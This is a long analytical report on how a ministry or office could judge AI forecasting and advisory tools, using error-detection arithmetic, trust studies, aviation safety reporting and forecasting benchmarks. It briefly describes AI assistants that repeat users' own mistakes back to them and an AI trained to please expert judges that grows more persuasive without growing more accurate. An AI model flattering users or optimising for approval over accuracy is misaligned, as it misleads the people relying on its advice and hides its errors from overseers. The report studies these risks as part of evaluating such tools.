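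### How many uses it takes to find a failure

A forecaster's miscalibration shows up only over many scored questions, but an analyst who reads the forecaster's reasoning may see at once that it misread the question or relied on an outdated article.

If the forecaster makes a visible error of this kind in 2% of uses, the chance of n uses without one is 0.98ⁿ. This first falls below 5% at n = 149, so the office needs 149 uses for a 95% chance of the error appearing at least once. If staff notice only one in five of these errors, they notice one in 0.4% of uses, and the office needs 748 uses for a 95% chance that they notice at least one. The table gives the same calculation for other failure rates and shows how long an office would need at ten questions a week.

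| Failure rate | Uses needed if staff notice every failure | Time | Uses needed if staff notice one in five | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 3 weeks | 149 | 15 weeks |
| 2% | 149 | 15 weeks | 748 | 1.4 years |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5.7 years | 14,978 | 29 years |

A single error may look like an accident, but seeing it three times might be enough to suggest a pattern. The office needs 313 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing the 2% error three times, even if its staff notice every occurrence.

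The same formula shows how far an office can trust a clean record. If it has seen no failure in n uses, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, because that is roughly the value of p that solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. After 150 uses with no observed failure, the rate could still be as high as 2%. If staff notice only one failure in five, the bound is five times higher, at 10%. These figures assume that the failure rate stays the same and that one failure doesn't make another more likely. A new version of the tool or a new kind of question would break the first assumption.

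An office can't learn about rare errors in its most important decisions this way. If it makes four such decisions a year, it would need 37 years to reach 149. After three years and 12 decisions without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 22%. Routine questions provide more data, but important decisions often arise in unusual situations, where the tool may fail more often. It would also be too dangerous for the office to discover by experience that its forecaster underestimates the risk of a war.

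### How people respond to errors

People who see a tool make mistakes may still draw the wrong lesson. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people could earn money from a statistical model's forecasts or from a person's, either their own or someone else's. In the first, 361 people played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students would do. Some first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students next to the true results, some saw how their own forecasts did, some saw both, and some saw neither. Everyone then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or their own for ten paid forecasts.

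People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, although choosing it would have earned them more on average ($1.78 against $1.38). Their confidence in the model averaged 2.49 on a five-point scale, against 3.04 for people with no experience of it. Seeing their own forecasts fail did not significantly reduce their confidence in themselves. The pattern also held when people ranked US states by airline passengers, a task where their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were among the least likely to choose it.

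These people had to choose one forecaster for all their paid forecasts, so they could not follow the model in some cases and overrule it in others. They learned that the model made mistakes but had little chance to learn where it made them. An official who drops an AI forecaster after one embarrassing miss makes the same all-or-nothing choice.

People can also err by trusting language models too much. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability and similar subjects. Participants then discussed five of the questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. The researchers had told the model to argue for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group.

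When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, they followed the helpful model 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%. Trust started high and fell only when people had evidence of errors. In a separate comparison, people followed language models 83% of the time and human advisers 65%.

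Students in a preliminary test got only 47% of the questions right, about the same as guessing, so participants had little knowledge of their own to check the advice against. They also got feedback much faster than a policy office would. And a model that is always wrong is easier to detect than one that fails on a few kinds of question. Still, participants who got feedback adjusted their trust within five conversations, while those who got none learned almost nothing in the same number.

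*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) also found that people who saw a generative AI tool make more errors were willing to pay less to use it. Together, these experiments suggest that visible errors lower trust in language models, as they do in older algorithms. Trust seems to start higher for language models, though differences in tasks and participants make the comparison uncertain.

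### The child-welfare screeners

A fault in a program used by Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, shows what trained staff do when a tool is wrong in real work. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a program that scores each referral from 1 to 20, based on the chance that the child will later be removed from home or be the subject of another call. The riskiest cases were labeled "mandatory," meaning a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. A technical fault then put wrong values, often zeros, into the calculation, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score.

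De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. Workers investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have carried the label. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among cases displayed with a score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the rest. Their suspicions were often right, since more than half of the underscored cases they investigated led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the others.

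De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well because they heard the call, could look up the original records, and had learned the job before the program arrived. Staff hired later might not do as well. An AI forecaster could remove all three advantages. If it does the reading, the analyst sees only the sources it selected, and within a few years the analyst may be someone who has never made a forecast without it. A ministry can guard against this by having analysts write down their own probability, with reasons, before they see the tool's answer.

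The overrides corrected individual cases, but they don't show that anyone had worked out what was wrong with the program. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers might have detected the fault if the program had displayed the values behind each score. The county might also have found it sooner by looking for patterns in the overrides.

### Error patterns and updates

A tool's errors are easier to learn if they follow a simple rule. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people inspect objects on a simulated production line with advice from an AI. They varied how simple the AI's errors were to describe, how consistently it made them, and how many features each object had. When the errors were simple and consistent, people understood them better and performed better together with the AI. A forecaster that always fails on questions about one country may therefore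 be more useful than a slightly more accurate one whose errors seem random.

*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, a second paper by the same group that year, showed that an update can make the AI more accurate but the team less accurate. In an invented example, an AI forecaster answers 100 questions, getting the 80 about large countries right and the 20 about small countries wrong. Analysts know this, so they research the small countries themselves and get 18 right, which brings the team's total to 98. A new version gets all 20 small-country questions right but makes ten scattered errors on the large countries, so its own score rises from 80 to 90. Analysts who keep their old habits still get 18 of the small-country questions right, but they now accept ten wrong answers about large countries, and the team's total falls to 88.

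Bansal and colleagues called an update compatible if it stays right where users have learned to trust it. They found that ordinary training methods did not produce compatible updates on data from three high-stakes fields. They proposed a method that penalizes new errors more heavily, though this usually reduces accuracy somewhat. An office that buys an AI forecaster can't retrain the model, but it can run each new version on old questions and give its analysts a list of the answers that went from right to wrong.

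### Whether practice helps

More practice with a language model does not necessarily teach people when to doubt it. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), participants discussed news items with an AI over four weeks. The conversations reduced their belief in false items, but participants showed no lasting improvement in judging news on their own. The study had no comparison group working without AI, so it can't show whether the AI held them back. It also can't show whether people learn where an AI fails, because the researchers removed the six of 55 items that the AI got wrong.

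A short course may not help much either. *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) tested an AI literacy lesson on people who ranked emergency survival items with help from an AI assistant. The lesson had no significant effect on their final rankings. The assistant also tended to repeat people's mistakes. Each additional wrong item in a person's first ranking was associated with about a quarter of an extra wrong item in the assistant's advice. The more of a person's errors the assistant repeated, the worse their final ranking was.

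When an AI forecaster agrees with a user's mistaken belief, the error is hard to notice because the user was already convinced of the wrong answer. These errors also vary from user to user, so an analyst might test the tool carefully and never see the error her colleague gets. An office could reduce the problem by getting the tool's forecast before anyone tells it what the analyst thinks.

Feedback seems to matter more than practice or instruction. It was the deciding factor in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, and in the abdominal pain trial, doctors who had forms and feedback did almost as well as those who also had the computer. An office that uses a forecaster for three years without checking its answers may therefore know little more about where the forecaster fails than it did at the start.

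### Aviation's confidential reports

Twenty offices that each ask ten questions a week would together reach 2,995 uses in 15 weeks. If they told each other about every error, they could find one that occurs in 0.1% of uses as quickly as a single office finds one that occurs in 2%. Aviation has the longest experience of getting people to share errors.

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance while approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain. Everyone on board died. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

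The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by paying NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and NASA has no power to punish those who report. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report. Two analysts, usually former pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. If it describes a hazard, they can alert whoever can fix it. They may telephone the person who wrote it for details. Then they remove everything that could identify her, return the part of the form with her name, and destroy the original.

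The FAA also rewards pilots for reporting their own violations. It waives fines and licence suspensions if a pilot reports within ten days, the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and it was her first in five years. The reporting system received about 400 reports a month at first and now generally receives more than 10,000. It has collected over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport said it would enlarge the X painted on an unused area of pavement and move it closer to the runway so that pilots would not think the area was in use.

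NASA acknowledges that nobody knows how many accidents the system has prevented. NASA can't order anyone to act on an alert, and staff fully analyse only some of the reports, about a fifth according to an older InvestigateWest article. Collecting reports is therefore not enough. A collision in Washington on January 29, 2025, shows what can happen when nobody acts on the pattern in the reports.

An Army helicopter and an airliner collided at night near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Gizmodo reports that investigators counted 15,214 events in which aircraft came close to each other, 85 of them serious. According to *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), from the NTSB, the agency that investigates accidents, the FAA had data showing repeated close encounters between helicopters and airplanes but did not analyse the data sufficiently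 or act on it in time. The FAA also failed to act when local controllers raised concerns. The Army took little part in safety reporting, so its safety staff did not know that its helicopters routinely flew above the permitted height.

The Washington Examiner's *NTSB: FAA failures set the stage for deadly DC midair crash* reports that the FAA mostly reviewed close calls one at a time, asking whether someone had broken a rule. An investigator told the board that FAA staff feared retaliation and that managers often discouraged reports "because it made the facility look bad". Confidential reporting to NASA had existed for almost 50 years by then, but it hadn't removed these pressures inside the FAA.

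Repeated success probably also made the danger harder to see. Controllers at the airport often let helicopter pilots keep themselves clear of other aircraft by sight. Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, explains that this had worked so often that a controller, especially a busy one, could find it harder to notice when it was failing. Analysts could likewise become less likely to notice a forecaster's errors after its first hundred good answers. If they caught half its errors in the first month but one in ten by the third year, its record would look better even if it had not improved.

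### Reporting errors in AI tools

In the US, health care, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity have set up reporting systems modeled on aviation's. AI reporting schemes tend to work differently. The public AI Incident Database relies mostly on press reports, which cover harms that somebody noticed and made public. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the GSA contract clause requires vendors to report a material loss of performance. None of these is designed for an analyst to report a near miss, such as a bad forecast caught by luck before it reached a minister.

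A reporting system for government users of epistemic AI could borrow much from NASA's system for pilots, such as having a host with no power over the analysts' careers. But it would have to handle confidentiality differently. A pilot's report is useful without her name because it still describes the runway and the instructions. In a report about a forecasting tool, the most revealing detail may be the question itself, since it shows what the government is considering. Staff would have to replace the question with a similar one on a harmless subject and check that the tool makes the same mistake. This might work for a misread deadline but not for an error that depends on one country's politics.

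Vendors could see many more uses of a tool than any single agency, but they usually don't learn what the user decided or whether she noticed an error. They also have a commercial reason to understate failures. An independent host could combine vendors' evidence with agencies', but it would need someone with the authority to suspend a tool or change a rule when a pattern of failures appeared.

### What testing can replace

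An office can learn much of this without putting decisions at risk. Red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a tool fail, is especially efficient when the testers have a good idea where to look. Suppose the forecaster's 2% error rate comes entirely from questions about countries with little press coverage in English. These make up 5% of the office's questions, and the forecaster fails on 40% of them. In ordinary use, the office would need to ask 149 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, while a tester who suspected the cause and asked only about those countries would need six.

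Benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with known answers, work well for finding common errors. An organization can rerun one on every new version and compare results within hours. Neither benchmarks nor tests on historical records find a failure that nobody thought to include. In Allegheny County, part of the fault was in the live database queries that supplied the program's inputs, so a test on correctly prepared historical records would have missed it. Shadow use, or running the tool beside the existing process without letting it affect decisions, could have exposed the fault if someone had compared the live inputs with the records.

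Nobody can count the errors that staff miss in real work without a separate check, but an office can plant 25 errors in a simulated exercise and see how many its analysts catch. If they catch five, the one-in-five columns of the table apply. They will probably catch a larger share than they would in real work, since people in an exercise expect tricks and have more time. De-Arteaga and colleagues make a related point about laboratory studies of child-welfare decisions, where people may behave differently because no real child is at risk.

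An office has to use a tool in real work to learn whether its analysts keep checking it when they are busy, whether they report their own mistakes, and whether a manager changes a rule in response. It can start with minor decisions, where a bad answer does little harm. Other offices can share a list of known errors in a day, but the office has to develop the habit of looking for new ones itself.

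The ministry starts in January 2027 and asks ten questions a week. By this arithmetic, an error that occurs in 2% of uses would probably have appeared by mid-April if analysts notice every error, and by about June 2028 if they notice one in five. Better checking would therefore save more than a year, a larger gain than starting a few months earlier. By its decision in January 2030, the ministry will have asked about 1,560 questions. An error that occurs once in a thousand uses has about a 79% chance of being noticed by then if analysts notice every error, but only about 27% if they notice one in five. Analysts who notice only one in five would probably have to learn of this error from testers or other offices.

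## How many scored forecasts a track record needs

An analyst can use a list of an AI forecaster's known errors to see where to be careful, but she needs a track record to judge whether the AI is more accurate overall than her colleagues. The time it takes to build one depends on how many questions her office asks, how similar they are and how far in the future they resolve.

### The Brier score and calibration

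The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Here are two invented forecasters answering the same three questions.

| Question | Outcome | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
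| Will parliament pass the bill by June? | Yes | 90% | 0.01 | 70% | 0.09 |
| Will the two countries sign a treaty by June? | No | 60% | 0.36 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Will the company release its model by June? | No | 20% | 0.04 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Brier score | | | 0.137 | | 0.143 |

A leads by about 0.007. If the countries had signed the treaty, A would have scored 0.070 and B would still have scored 0.143, so that one outcome would have increased A's lead more than tenfold. Someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25.

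Three questions are too few to show whether a forecaster is calibrated, and even 100 give only a rough idea. Calibration means that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events a 70% chance, anywhere from 61 to 79 of them could easily happen. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecaster useful. In Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament for AI forecasters, 33% of the yes-or-no questions resolved Yes. Someone who answered 33% to every one would have been well calibrated, with a Brier score of about 0.22, but their forecasts wouldn't have shown which events were more likely than others.

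### Telling two forecasters apart

The comparison between A and B uses the difference between their squared errors on each question. In the example, the differences are 0.08 in A's favour, 0.11 in B's and 0.05 in A's. Each is much larger than the average difference, so three questions are too few to show whether A or B forecasts better.

Let δ be the true average difference, the one that would emerge over an endless supply of questions, and σ the standard deviation of the differences. The average over n questions has a standard error of σ/√n. To count as significant at the 5% level, the observed average has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of that, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting δ equal to (1.96 + 0.84)σ/√n and solving for n gives

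n = ((1.96 + 0.84)σ/δ)²

With δ = 0.02 and σ = 0.2, n is 784. Halving δ quadruples the number, to 3,136.

An office that resolves 10 questions a month would need about six and a half years to reach 784. The ministry in the earlier example, with ten a week, would need 18 months, and an organization that resolves 300 a month would need less than three months. Metaculus's spring 2026 tournament ran at about a third of that pace, with 327 questions in just over three months. Metaculus announced on its *FutureEval* page that the whole summer tournament would have 300 to 500. The Forecasting Research Institute uses 500 questions in each round of ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters. It waits 50 days before ranking a new system, because its analysis found that a reliable estimate requires about that many days of predictions. Some questions also never produce a score, such as the 30 of 327 that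 Metaculus had to annul.

### Correlated questions

The formula assumes that every question is a separate test. Twenty questions about one war are not, because a forecaster that misjudges the war will get many of them wrong together. If the questions come in clusters of m, and the score differences within a cluster have a correlation of ρ, the number needed grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

For clusters of 20 with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.2, or 4.8.

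| Questions | Number needed | At 10 a month | At 10 a week | At 300 a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 784 | 6.5 years | 1.5 years | 2.6 months |
| Clusters of 5, correlation 0.2 | 1,411 | 12 years | 2.7 years | 4.7 months |
| Clusters of 20, correlation 0.2 | 3,763 | 31 years | 7.2 years | 12.5 months |

A policy office is likely to ask clustered questions because it works on a few subjects. Adding more questions about the same war helps very little. If the correlation between them is 0.2, no number of them is worth more than five independent questions. The office would learn faster by adding questions on subjects it doesn't handle, provided that the forecaster's skill on those helps predict its skill on the office's own subjects.

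### Real values of σ and δ

A δ of 0.02 is realistic. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Forecasting Research Institute, October 2025) reported a difficulty-adjusted score of 0.081 for superforecasters on ForecastBench, with the best AI model about 0.02 behind.

σ depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. When the chances are near even, σ is about as large as the typical gap between their forecasts, so a σ of 0.2 corresponds to forecasts about 20 percentage points apart. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, reports that superforecasters beat the market price by an average of 0.0173 on 57 questions, with a 95% interval of 0.0016 to 0.0354. That interval implies a much smaller σ of about 0.065, at which about 110 questions would be enough to confirm a lead of 0.0173. The superforecasters had seen a recent market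 price before they answered, which probably kept their forecasts close to it. Forecasters who start from separate information will disagree more.

Metaculus uses a different score. If an event happens, a team of bots scores 100 × ln(bots' probability / humans' probability) against a team of humans. In that case, the bots would score −20 if they had said 50% and the humans 61%. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus calls Pros, led the ten best bots by 1.25 points on 99 questions. The 95% interval ran from a Pro lead of 4.87 to a bot lead of 2.37, which implies a σ of about 18 points. Confirming a true lead of 1.25 would take about 1,650 questions, or 17 such tournaments, which is more than five years at three tournaments a year. In the second quarter of 2025, the Pros led by 20 points, a lead large enough for one tournament to confirm.

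The closer AI forecasters get to the best humans, the harder it is to tell who is ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses whether the gaps will stay small because much of the future is unpredictable. It describes a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6% on sports and film revenues. The blogger still gives 70 to 30 odds that AI will far surpass the best humans.

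A ministry needs to know whether a forecaster beats its own analysts, and rarely which of two excellent forecasters is better. The difference between a forecaster and the analysts may be larger than the difference between two excellent forecasters. If δ is 0.05 and σ is 0.2, 126 independent questions are enough, which would take about three months at ten questions a week.

### Forecasts about distant events

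Asking more questions each month does not produce a long-range record any sooner, because a five-year forecast takes five years to resolve. A ministry that starts in January 2027 and decides in January 2030 will have no complete record of forecasts that looked more than three years ahead, and its scored two-year forecasts will all date from the first year. The Astral Codex Ten trial's 7% forecast about colds in 2040 may not be scored until 2041.

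Scoring only the early results can mislead. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of 50 events a 20% chance of happening by 2032, so about ten will happen. By 2029, four have happened and the other 46 questions are still open. If an analyst scores only the resolved questions, the forecaster will seem to have been wrong every time, because it called all four events unlikely.

The ministry could rely on short-range results if the forecasters who do best on next month's questions also do best on questions about five years from now. There is little evidence that they do. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 paper by Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters looking 300 days ahead could separate events that would happen from those that would not as reliably as ordinary forecasters looking 60 days ahead. Good forecasters' advantage therefore seems to last for most of a year,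 at least among people, but five years is about six times as long as 300 days.

AI forecasters may also do well on short-range questions for reasons that matter less at long range. Telling the Future describes an agent from the startup Preseen that read Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's election board and checked Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. Such thorough research helps much more with a question that closes next week than with one about 2032. The same article credits AI with grounding nearly every part of a forecast in historical base rates, which could help at any range. Nobody seems to have published a live test of language models on questions several years ahead, because the models have not existed long enough.

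### Back-testing and leaked answers

Back-testing avoids the wait for outcomes. A developer asks the system about past events, gives it only information from before each question's date, and scores the answers immediately. Startups can also wipe an AI's memory, change its instructions and run it again on the same questions.

Answers can leak into tests on past questions. The outcome may be in the model's training data, and telling the model to ignore it is not a reliable fix. A search for old news may return an article that its publisher updated later, or one with the wrong date. Suppose a forecaster's true Brier score is 0.20, but it finds the answer to one question in ten and scores almost zero on those. Its measured score is then about 0.18. That false lead of 0.02 is as large as the real lead in the sample-size example, and adding questions only makes it look more certain.

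Some claims that AI can match human forecasters come from back-tests. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* reports a Brier Index score of 71.0 on 400 past ForecastBench questions, compared with 70.9 for the median superforecaster. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this index is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. The result may well be sound, but a live tournament would be a stronger test because nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are made.

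Forethought suggests training language models on nothing written after a strict cutoff date. A capable model trained on nothing later than 2015 could make a real five-year forecast about 2020, and researchers could score it the same day. This is the most promising way to avoid the five-year wait. But it would test a forecasting method rather than the model that the ministry will use in 2030, and a method that worked for 2015 to 2020 might do badly in years when AI itself is changing the pace of events.

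### AI forecasters in late 2026

In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for the top system, from the startup Cassi AI, and 0.14 to 0.16 for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, which make up half of the benchmark. ForecastBench generates the other half automatically from databases of prices, conflicts and similar figures, which software has an advantage in looking up.

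A high p-value means that the results are compatible with equal accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy is equal. The human data are also small and old. Dominus reports that 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and that their scores are based on 57 resolved market questions and 521 from databases. The AI systems answered different questions, so the institute adjusts for difficulty. It acknowledges that this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time.

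Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, makes the same point in *Not So Fast*. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a forecaster's warning that with so many systems entering, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 update pointed out that the benchmark compares a single AI's forecast with the median of a crowd. This favours the humans, because a crowd's median is usually more accurate than most of its members. The institute promised a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

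Dominus tested 527 entries against market prices, which reflect the forecasts of a crowd. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none beat it once he corrected for running so many tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. ForecastBench usually shows entrants a recent market price, and much of their accuracy comes from that price. The benchmark's own simple models score 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, barely better than guessing, and 68.1 with it. An entrant who submitted the price unchanged would score 70.9. A ministry asking about its own plans will usually have no market price to supply. Without one, startups' systems would do better than the simple models because they can do their own research, but ForecastBench doesn't show by how much.

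Metaculus's tournaments compare human forecasters, called Pros, with a team of ten bots on the same questions. The Pros get three days for each question and can talk to one another, while the bots forecast in the last hour and a half. Metaculus picks the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on the shared questions can't get a bot onto the team.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against the Pros | 95% interval |
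|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6.0 (calculated from the p-value) |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the latest gap between the Pros and the bots. If the Pros really were ahead by 0.26 points, confirming it would take over a thousand times as many questions as the tournament had. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine of ten in the spring.

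An AI won Metaculus's seasonal cup for the first time on September 5, but the cup had hundreds of entrants, so the winner probably needed luck as well as skill. In the spring bot tournament, 297 questions were not enough to clearly separate any of the top ten bots from the others. The trading profits some startups report are even harder to interpret, because traders who lose money have less reason to talk about it.

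On public questions that resolve within a few months, the best AI forecasters are about as accurate as the best humans, and the available data can't show which group is more accurate. This is enough for a ministry to take an AI forecaster seriously. It is weaker evidence of how accurate the forecaster would be on the ministry's own questions, which may depend on confidential information or look several years ahead.

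### Records when the model changes

AI companies replace their models every few months. At ten questions a week, the ministry would score about 170 forecasts in four months, so a model would usually be out of date before anyone could tell whether it was 0.02 better than a rival. The ministry therefore has to decide, when a model is replaced, how much of the old version's record should count for the new one.

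A bot's score can depend a lot on its model and settings, as Metaculus's own bots show. They all use the same prompt, and most use the same news search. In spring 2026, a bot running GPT-5.1 with high reasoning scored 11.3 points against the others, while one running the same model at its standard setting scored 4.6. That gap is wider than the one between first and twelfth place. A bot running the newer GPT-5.2, also with high reasoning, scored 8.6. The lower score could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model forecasts better.

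The scaffold also matters increasingly. Metaculus surveyed 39 developers who had entered its fall 2025 tournament and concluded that scaffolding choices make a much larger difference once everyone uses the strongest models. Its best simple bot came second of 96 in the second quarter of 2025 but 18th of 173 in spring 2026.

Outside developers could change their bots during the season, so the winning bot's score reflects its developer's skill in choosing models, testing changes and catching bugs, as well as the software. That may be the most useful kind of record for a ministry that will go through several versions of its software before 2030, as long as the people who earned it stay, because the ministry will depend on the developer to manage each change.

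Good records from several developers may also be less independent than they look. Of the ten highest-ranked outside developers who answered Metaculus's spring survey, nine used GPT-5.4. A flaw in that model could have affected all nine bots.

The most reliable way to carry a track record over to a new version is to run it alongside the old one on questions that are still open. Two versions of one product will often give similar answers, which keeps σ small. If σ is 0.065, the ministry needs about 83 independent questions to detect a difference of 0.02. At ten questions a week, that takes roughly two months, and the contract should require the vendor to keep the old version running that long. Testing the new version on old questions is quicker, but its training data may include the outcomes, so it may score better only because it has seen the answers. With either test, users still have to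 find out where the new version fails.

The analysts' own scored forecasts remain a useful baseline for each new version, whatever the vendor does. The analysts have to keep adding to them, or the ministry will end up comparing the latest AI with old human forecasts, as ForecastBench does with forecasts from 2024.

### Advice that no outcome can settle

If a ministry takes a strategy adviser's recommendation to delay a rule, it never sees what would have happened without the delay. The same is true of a company that delays a release. But some of the advice can still be scored. If the adviser recommends waiting because the largest companies will publish their own safety standards by June, that forecast can be scored in June.

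The central claim is usually about cause and effect, and an ordinary conditional forecast may not show whether it is true. Astral Codex Ten calls this a known flaw in such forecasts. For example, a forecaster might give a high chance of an AI accident if the ministry passes an emergency rule, because governments pass emergency rules when an accident already looks likely. An official who concluded from this forecast that the rule causes accidents would be wrong, even if the forecast were perfectly calibrated.

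Blinded comparison by experts is the best-developed substitute for an outcome. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Eventually, the Steam Drill Always Wins* (2026) excerpts a draft by Stanford law professor Julian Nyarko and others. Sixteen professors of contract law wrote questions of the kind students ask in office hours, answered some of them, and then judged pairs of anonymous answers by colleagues and by two AI systems. The AI answers won about 75% of the time. The professors flagged 3.5% of the AI answers as likely to mislead students, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. The AI answers had about the same advantage on questions with a definite answer as on policy questions, where a good answer depends on weighing arguments.

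The study's 2,918 comparisons come from 40 questions and 16 judges, so they are clustered like the questions about one war. Experts may also reward fluent writing, so Nyarko's group measured features such as length, structure and confident tone, and tested how much of the preference those features could explain. A ministry that copied the method would need to do the same, and to include experts who disagree with one another about policy.

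Results also vary between studies. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of scholarly articles were better than excellent human ones on every measure they could construct. They cite two smaller comparisons with opposite results. On 119 articles at one medical journal, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. At a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

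All these studies measure what experts approve of. If experts share a mistake, an AI that repeats it will score well. An AI trained to please them could also become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. Forethought's August 2024 essay by Finnveden suggests checks that depend less on approval. Evaluators could test whether an AI contradicts itself when talking to different audiences, and whether people answer factual questions about a subject better or worse after discussing it with the AI. Groups with opposing politics could each train an AI to seek the truth and see whether the AIs' answers converge.

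Such checks can expose a bad adviser, but an adviser could pass them all and still be wrong. Several AIs trained on much the same text may make the same error. This matters most for ethical advice, such as how to treat digital minds, where experts have no agreed standard and no later event will show whether the advice was right. An official can reasonably accept a 7% forecast from a system with a good record even if she can't reproduce the reasoning, but she has no comparable reason to accept an AI's ethical conclusion unless she can follow the argument and finds it convincing.

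## How the public comes to trust a source, and why the first one is hard to displace

A ministry can test an AI forecaster on the ministry's own questions, but most citizens will never do this. Their trust still matters. A public claim checker is useless if readers ignore it, and a minister who delays a popular technology because of a forecast will have to persuade voters that the forecast deserved to be taken seriously.

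### Judging a source without checking it

How much people can check depends on their resources. Finnveden notes that an organization with its own AI developers could repeat a company's main experiments. Someone who is busy or lacks the technical basics has to rely on a track record or the endorsement of a person or institution they already trust.

People also care whether a source takes sides. *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)* (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 70% of Republicans and 29% of Democrats said that fact-checkers were biased. A correction can seem more credible because of the sources it links to. Raters find social media corrections more helpful when the corrections cite unbiased sources, according to *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks*.

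Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs (2024) tested how much the source of a fact-check and its explanation affect trust in *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media*. They showed 1,810 Americans 36 social media posts, half of them misleading. Depending on the group, the misleading posts came with nothing, a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a community-written note explaining what was wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, trust averaged 0.59 for the expert flag, 0.57 for the community flag and 0.63 for the note. Adding an explanation therefore affected trust more than who had raised the flag. No group saw an explanation written by experts, so the experiment can't show whose explanations people trust most.

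Politics mattered about as much, with Biden supporters rating the notes at 0.68 and Trump supporters at 0.58. Participants also trusted a correction slightly less when the misleading post suited their own side (0.58) than when it suited the other side (0.62).

Experience should be a better guide than any of these, but only for people who find out whether the source was right. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who got no feedback kept following a language model that was always wrong. Someone who reads a correction about a distant war usually gets no feedback either.

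How much people use a source may also differ from how much they trust it. In *Fact Checking Chatbot* (2024), participants trusted government fact-checks most but followed them least, and did the opposite with AI. Most of the headlines in the study were political, so some participants may have felt that the government was checking itself. Users of the social network X often ask its chatbot, Grok, whether a post is true. Counting those questions would show that people find Grok convenient, but not that they believe it.

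### Why few people read a score sheet

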